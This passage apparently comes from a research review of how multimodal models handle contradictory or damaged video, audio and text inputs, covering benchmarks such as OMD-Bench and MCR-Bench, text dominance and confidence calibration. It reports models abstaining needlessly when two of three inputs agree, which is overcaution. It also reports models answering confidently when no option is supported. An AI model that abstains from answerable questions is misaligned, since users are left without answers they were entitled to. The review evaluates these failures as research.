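Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that models abstain too often when two inputs are replaced and too rarely when all three are. The human standard behind this conclusion is odd, because people abstained in about 1% of cases with two inputs replaced and 98% with all three replaced, though someone who had only the inputs could not tell these cases apart. With two replaced, the video might show a dog and the audio play thunder, while the text still describes the guitar the question is about. With all three replaced, the inputs usually show three different things as well.

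The appendix describes a labeling procedure that probably explains the difference. Annotators identified what each input showed, then used an answer key to look up which option it supported. They chose the option with the most support and abstained if there was a tie. If the answers for the dog and the thunder are not among the options, the guitar text supports the right answer and no other option has any support. With all three inputs replaced, no option has any support, so annotators abstain.

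A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't give but which fits its numbers, is that each replaced input has a small chance $p$ of supporting a wrong answer on the list. With two inputs replaced, that wrong answer ties with the right one, so people should abstain in about $2p$ of cases. With three replaced, it is the only answer with support, so people should give an answer in about $3p$ of cases. Across the two versions of the benchmark, the first rate is 1.2% to 1.8% and the second is 1.6% to 2.4%. Both imply that $p$ is between 0.5% and 0.9%.

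That is much lower than chance, since picking the three wrong answers at random from the other 26 things would make $p$ about 12%. The benchmark's options must therefore usually leave out the replacements' answers. The wording of some questions may also have helped annotators tell which input was relevant.

In another test, Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options and had two versions of Qwen3-Omni write their own answers. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 66% when all inputs matched, and from about 66% to 6% when two inputs were replaced, as we would expect if the models had been using the options to tell which input to believe. The evidence is not entirely clear, because accuracy was lowest when the text was the input left unchanged, which is strange for models that otherwise follow text.

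If the options do settle the matter, the criticism that models abstain too often when two inputs are replaced applies mostly within the test. A user who asks an open question about a video, a sound and a text that show three different things has the same problem as the booking system with two knees, and a model would be right to abstain or report the disagreement. Even within the test, a model can rule out options only if it knows the answer for all three things, whereas the annotators had an answer key.

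The rest of the criticism is sounder. When one of the three inputs is replaced, the other two still agree, so models that abstain, as they did in up to 18.2% of cases, are too cautious. When all three are replaced, no option has support, yet models still gave an answer in 19% to 85% of cases. This is a clear failure, although it is closer to failing to recognize that no option is supported than to failing to notice a conflict.

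### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average accuracy from 90.0% to 91.8% when all inputs matched, and from 61.6% to 65.7% when two inputs were replaced. When three were replaced, it lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.8%. The models abstained less in both conflict conditions, which raised accuracy where the benchmark scored an answer as correct but lowered it where abstaining was correct.

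Al Nazi and colleagues report that reasoning improved abstention for eight of the ten models. They measure the gap between a model's abstention rate and the human rate, averaged over the four levels of replacement. For Gemini 2.0, the average gap fell from 21.1 to 19.5 points, even though its abstention rate with all three inputs replaced fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. This reported improvement depends entirely on the level where two inputs are replaced, for which the standard is questionable. Without that level, the gap rises from about 14 points to 18.

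Reasoning also made confidence less informative for several models. Six of the eight models with available probabilities had average confidence at or near 100% at every level. For the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, the area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 6.7% to 20.9%, close to the roughly 22% a random ranking would give. This is probably because the final letter is almost certain once the model has chosen an option in its written reasoning. Gemini 2.5's ranking, however, improved slightly.

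### Which input the models followed

Replacing only the text lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 70.5%. Replacing only the video lowered it to 83.9%, and replacing only the audio lowered it to 89.3%. Following the text is hard to justify when the video and audio agree with each other and contradict it. In one such case, the video and audio were of a car and the text was about bells. Asked where the car was developed, Gemini 2.5 answered Italy instead of Germany. However, models may recognize sounds less well than people do, and the work on relative uncertainty found that models tend to follow the input they are more certain about.

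Al Nazi and colleagues also report Shapley values for accuracy on the benchmark, treating a replaced input as absent. Text had the highest value for all ten models. Audio had a negative value for seven, and they conclude that it was harmful in most models.

That conclusion seems to be an artifact of the scoring. For Gemini 2.0, the value for audio is −0.24, and nearly all of it comes from one comparison. Accuracy was 10.2% when only the audio was original and 81.8% when nothing was, and the formula gives this difference a weight of one third:

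$$\tfrac13\,(0.102 - 0.818) \approx -0.24$$

But the right response differs between the two conditions. It is nearly always the factual answer when only the audio is original, and nearly always to abstain when no input is. A model that often abstains in both conditions therefore scores badly in the first and well in the second, which lowers its audio value in the formula. Consistent with this, the three models with positive audio values abstained least when all inputs were replaced. Accuracy with only one original input is easier to interpret. It averaged 79.6% for text, 68.7% for video and 36.4% for audio, so models made poor use of sound, but this doesn't show that sound misled them.

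### When one confident input decides the answer

Conflicting inputs can also cause errors in systems that read each input separately and then combine the results. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies such a system for recognizing emotions in video clips. The system calls a language model separately on the transcript, a description of the voice, a description of the face and posture, and all three together. Each call returns candidate emotions with confidence scores from 1 to 100. The system adds up the scores for each emotion and chooses the one with the highest total.

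Their term "modality sabotage" refers to a confident error in one input that overrides the others. They define two versions:

- Potential sabotage occurs when an input's top answer is wrong and has a confidence of at least 0.70.
- Successful sabotage also requires the combined answer to match that wrong answer.

Suppose the transcript supports "sad" with a score of 45, the face supports "sad" with 40, and the voice supports "angry" with 90. If we leave out the joint call for simplicity, "angry" wins by 90 to 85. But if labeled clips show that the voice reading is right only 40% of the time when its score is 90, that score should count for much less. Weighting inputs by their own confidence lets one input override the others when it is confidently wrong, which is when it should count least.

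Zhang and colleagues found that audio was the main source of sabotage and that text contributed most to correct answers. They focus on potential sabotage because the combined answer can match one input's wrong answer without that input having caused it. A stricter test would remove the suspect input and check whether the combined answer becomes correct.

They also had the model rate the quality of the data in each call, and multiplied its confidence by that rating. With GPT-5-nano as the language model, this lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on one dataset and 5 on another, and made no difference on the third. The same model produced both the rating and the confidence, so there was little reason to expect the rating to catch the model's errors.

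Combining the inputs preserved some useful information. On MELD, a set of clips from the series *Friends*, GPT-5-nano's combined top answer was right only 36% of the time, but the right emotion was among the top five 92% of the time. Because MELD has only seven emotions, a random ranking would place the right one in the top five 71% of the time.

Artificial data shows the weighting problem in its purest form. Geng (2026), in *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, represents audio, video and text by three numbers, where the sign is the answer and the size is the strength. In one type of case, two inputs have the right sign with a typical strength of 0.7, and the third has the wrong sign with a strength of 2.5. Weighting each number by its own size gives

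$$0.7^2 + 0.7^2 - 2.5^2 = -5.27$$

so the single wrong input wins easily, while a majority vote gives the right answer. Leaving out one type of case in which the benchmark expects an abstention, the majority vote was right 83.4% of the time and the weighted sum 49.9%.

### False descriptions of sounds

In the emotion system, every input is evidence about the same question. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests conflicts in which the question should determine which input to rely on. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 3,000 samples across three tasks: answering questions about a recording, recognizing a speaker's emotion, and identifying sounds such as a cough. Each recording comes with a true, false or irrelevant description, and the prompt warns that the description may be inaccurate. The table gives accuracy on the questions about recordings for four of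 the seven models tested.

| Model | Recording only | True description | False description | Irrelevant description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 72.8% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 81.8% |
| SALMONN-13B | 70.0% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Audio-Flamingo2 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 35.3% | 57.5% |

Poor audio recognition can't explain the third column, at least for Qwen2-Audio, which answered 87.5% correctly from the recording alone. Following the description on a yes-or-no question would make sense only if descriptions were right more often than that, and the prompt gave no reason to think so. Text dominance is easier to defend in emotion recognition, where the models were right only 24.5% to 49.9% of the time without a description. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study covering eight languages, reports a similar bias towards text in Qwen2-Audio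 and Ultravox.

Wang and colleagues used the highest token probability to measure the confidence of Qwen2-Audio and SeaLLMs-Audio, and found it about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, or higher. It fell slightly only when the description was irrelevant. Abstaining below a confidence threshold would therefore have been more likely to reject answers given with a harmless, irrelevant description than answers copied from a false one.

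The models' internal activity did differ between true and false descriptions. Simple classifiers trained on Qwen2-Audio's last layer distinguished the two with up to 98.0% accuracy. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model internally recognizing the inconsistency. The classifiers may instead have relied on the wording, because GPT-4o wrote the false descriptions by contradicting true statements, for example by turning "There are people speaking" into "There are no people speaking". A better test would pair the same description with two recordings, one for which it is true and one for which it is false.

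Warning Qwen2-Audio about its bias towards text had a limited effect. Accuracy with false descriptions rose from 1.5% to either 6.9% or 17.4% (the paper gives both figures). Fine-tuning on 1,000 mismatched pairs raised it to 42.1% but lowered accuracy with true descriptions from 100% to 90.9%. On the sound-identification task, which was not in the training data, accuracy with false descriptions rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. The model seems to have learned how to handle the training tasks more than it learned to check the recording in general.

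### Confidence when several inputs are damaged

Newer models show a milder version of the problem. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, damaged the text, images and sound in 273 questions by dropping words, adding visual noise or muting part of the audio. They asked four models to label their confidence as low, medium or high. The table gives the ECE and the share of wrong answers that had high confidence, before and after the most harmful combination of damage to all three inputs.

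| Model | High confidence when wrong, clean | High confidence when wrong, damaged | ECE, clean | ECE, damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5% | 28.0% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.8% | 29.2% | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 18.6% | 33.7% | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 23.4% | 35.2% | 7.6 | 11.9 |

Damage roughly doubled the share of errors made with high confidence for three of the models. About two-thirds of the errors still had low or medium confidence, so a confidence threshold would catch most of them. Its usefulness would depend on how many correct answers it also rejected, which these figures don't show.

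Some loss of confidence was justified. People's accuracy fell from 96.7% on clean inputs to 76.2% when all three inputs had the worst damage, and annotators found the original answer still defensible in only 84.8% of the cases they checked. The prompt stated that exactly one option was correct and included no way to abstain, so models could indicate uncertainty only by giving a lower confidence label.

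These inputs were damaged rather than contradictory, but in a separate probe Kang and colleagues replaced one clean input with a mismatched one. Answers followed the text in 66.7% of cases, the images in 81.2% and the sound in 82.0%. These figures total far more than 100%, presumably because an answer can agree with several inputs at once, so they don't show which input determines the answer when inputs directly conflict.

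Subtle damage to text may reduce accuracy more than obvious damage. Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models in the study were less accurate when the text had lost about 30% of its words than when it had lost about 70%, though the differences were only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Models may rely more on text that still looks mostly intact, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Checking for disagreement

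If confidence falls when inputs conflict, as it does in the odds calculation, a confidence threshold already works as a disagreement check. A separate check helps only when the combined confidence doesn't fall as it should. This happened with false descriptions in MCR-Bench, and largely with Gemini 2.5 in OMD-Bench. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that in MM-AQA, where evidence was mostly missing or damaged, thresholds on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's token probabilities were barely better than chance.

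OMD-Bench gives a rough idea of how much a perfect check could help. If a model using the check answered only when at least two of the three inputs showed the same thing, it would answer nearly all cases with at most one replaced input and abstain on most of the others. Gemini 2.5 was about 92% accurate with at most one input replaced and 68% accurate with more, while its average confidence was 99.4% and 98.1%. The check would therefore separate the two groups far more clearly than average confidence does. This estimate is optimistic because a real check would sometimes misread the inputs.

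Geng tested a rule of this kind on the artificial scores. The rule starts with the audio and video scores and obtains the text score if the two have different signs or if either is weak. It then answers if two strong scores agree and otherwise abstains. It answered 59.0% of the cases and got 91.8% of those right.

Whether the rule beats a majority vote depends on how the benchmark scores abstention. Under Geng's main scoring, the rule earned 0.48 points per case and the majority vote 0.25. When every abstention counted as an error, the rule's score fell to −0.06 and the majority vote's stayed at 0.25. The main scoring is somewhat arbitrary because it rewards abstention in only one of two types of case where no method can do better than a coin flip. In both types, two inputs support opposing answers and the third is uninformative. Rewarding abstention in both would raise the rule's score to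 0.83.

The advantage did not carry over to real data. On numerical features taken from video clips of people expressing opinions, the rule was right in 62.4% of all cases and the majority vote in 65.3%. With a tuned cut-off, the rule was right in 65.2%, but it answered 99.8% of the cases, so it almost never abstained.

None of these studies compares a disagreement check with a confidence threshold on the same real model. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, whose video classifiers made more errors when the combined confidence was below that of one branch. A separate check looks worth adding where confidence is known to ignore conflict, but there is no good evidence yet that it generally works better than a confidence threshold.

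Comparing separate readings of each input also has drawbacks. A model that takes all its inputs together needs an extra run for each one. The separate readings also have to be fairly accurate, or they will disagree very often. If two independent readings of seven possible emotions are each right 35% of the time, with their errors spread evenly, they disagree in about 81% of cases. Readings of inputs from the same source can also agree on the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it.

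Disagreement between inputs should trigger a closer look, but it is not by itself a good reason to abstain. A check for disagreement would flag every false caption, even when the user had asked only about the picture, and it would flag an old map whenever a speed limit had changed. If the question is about one input, the system can answer from that input, provided it is legible. If records of each input's reliability put one answer above the threshold, the system can give that answer and mention the conflict. Otherwise, it should report what each input supports and leave the choice to someone who can find out more.
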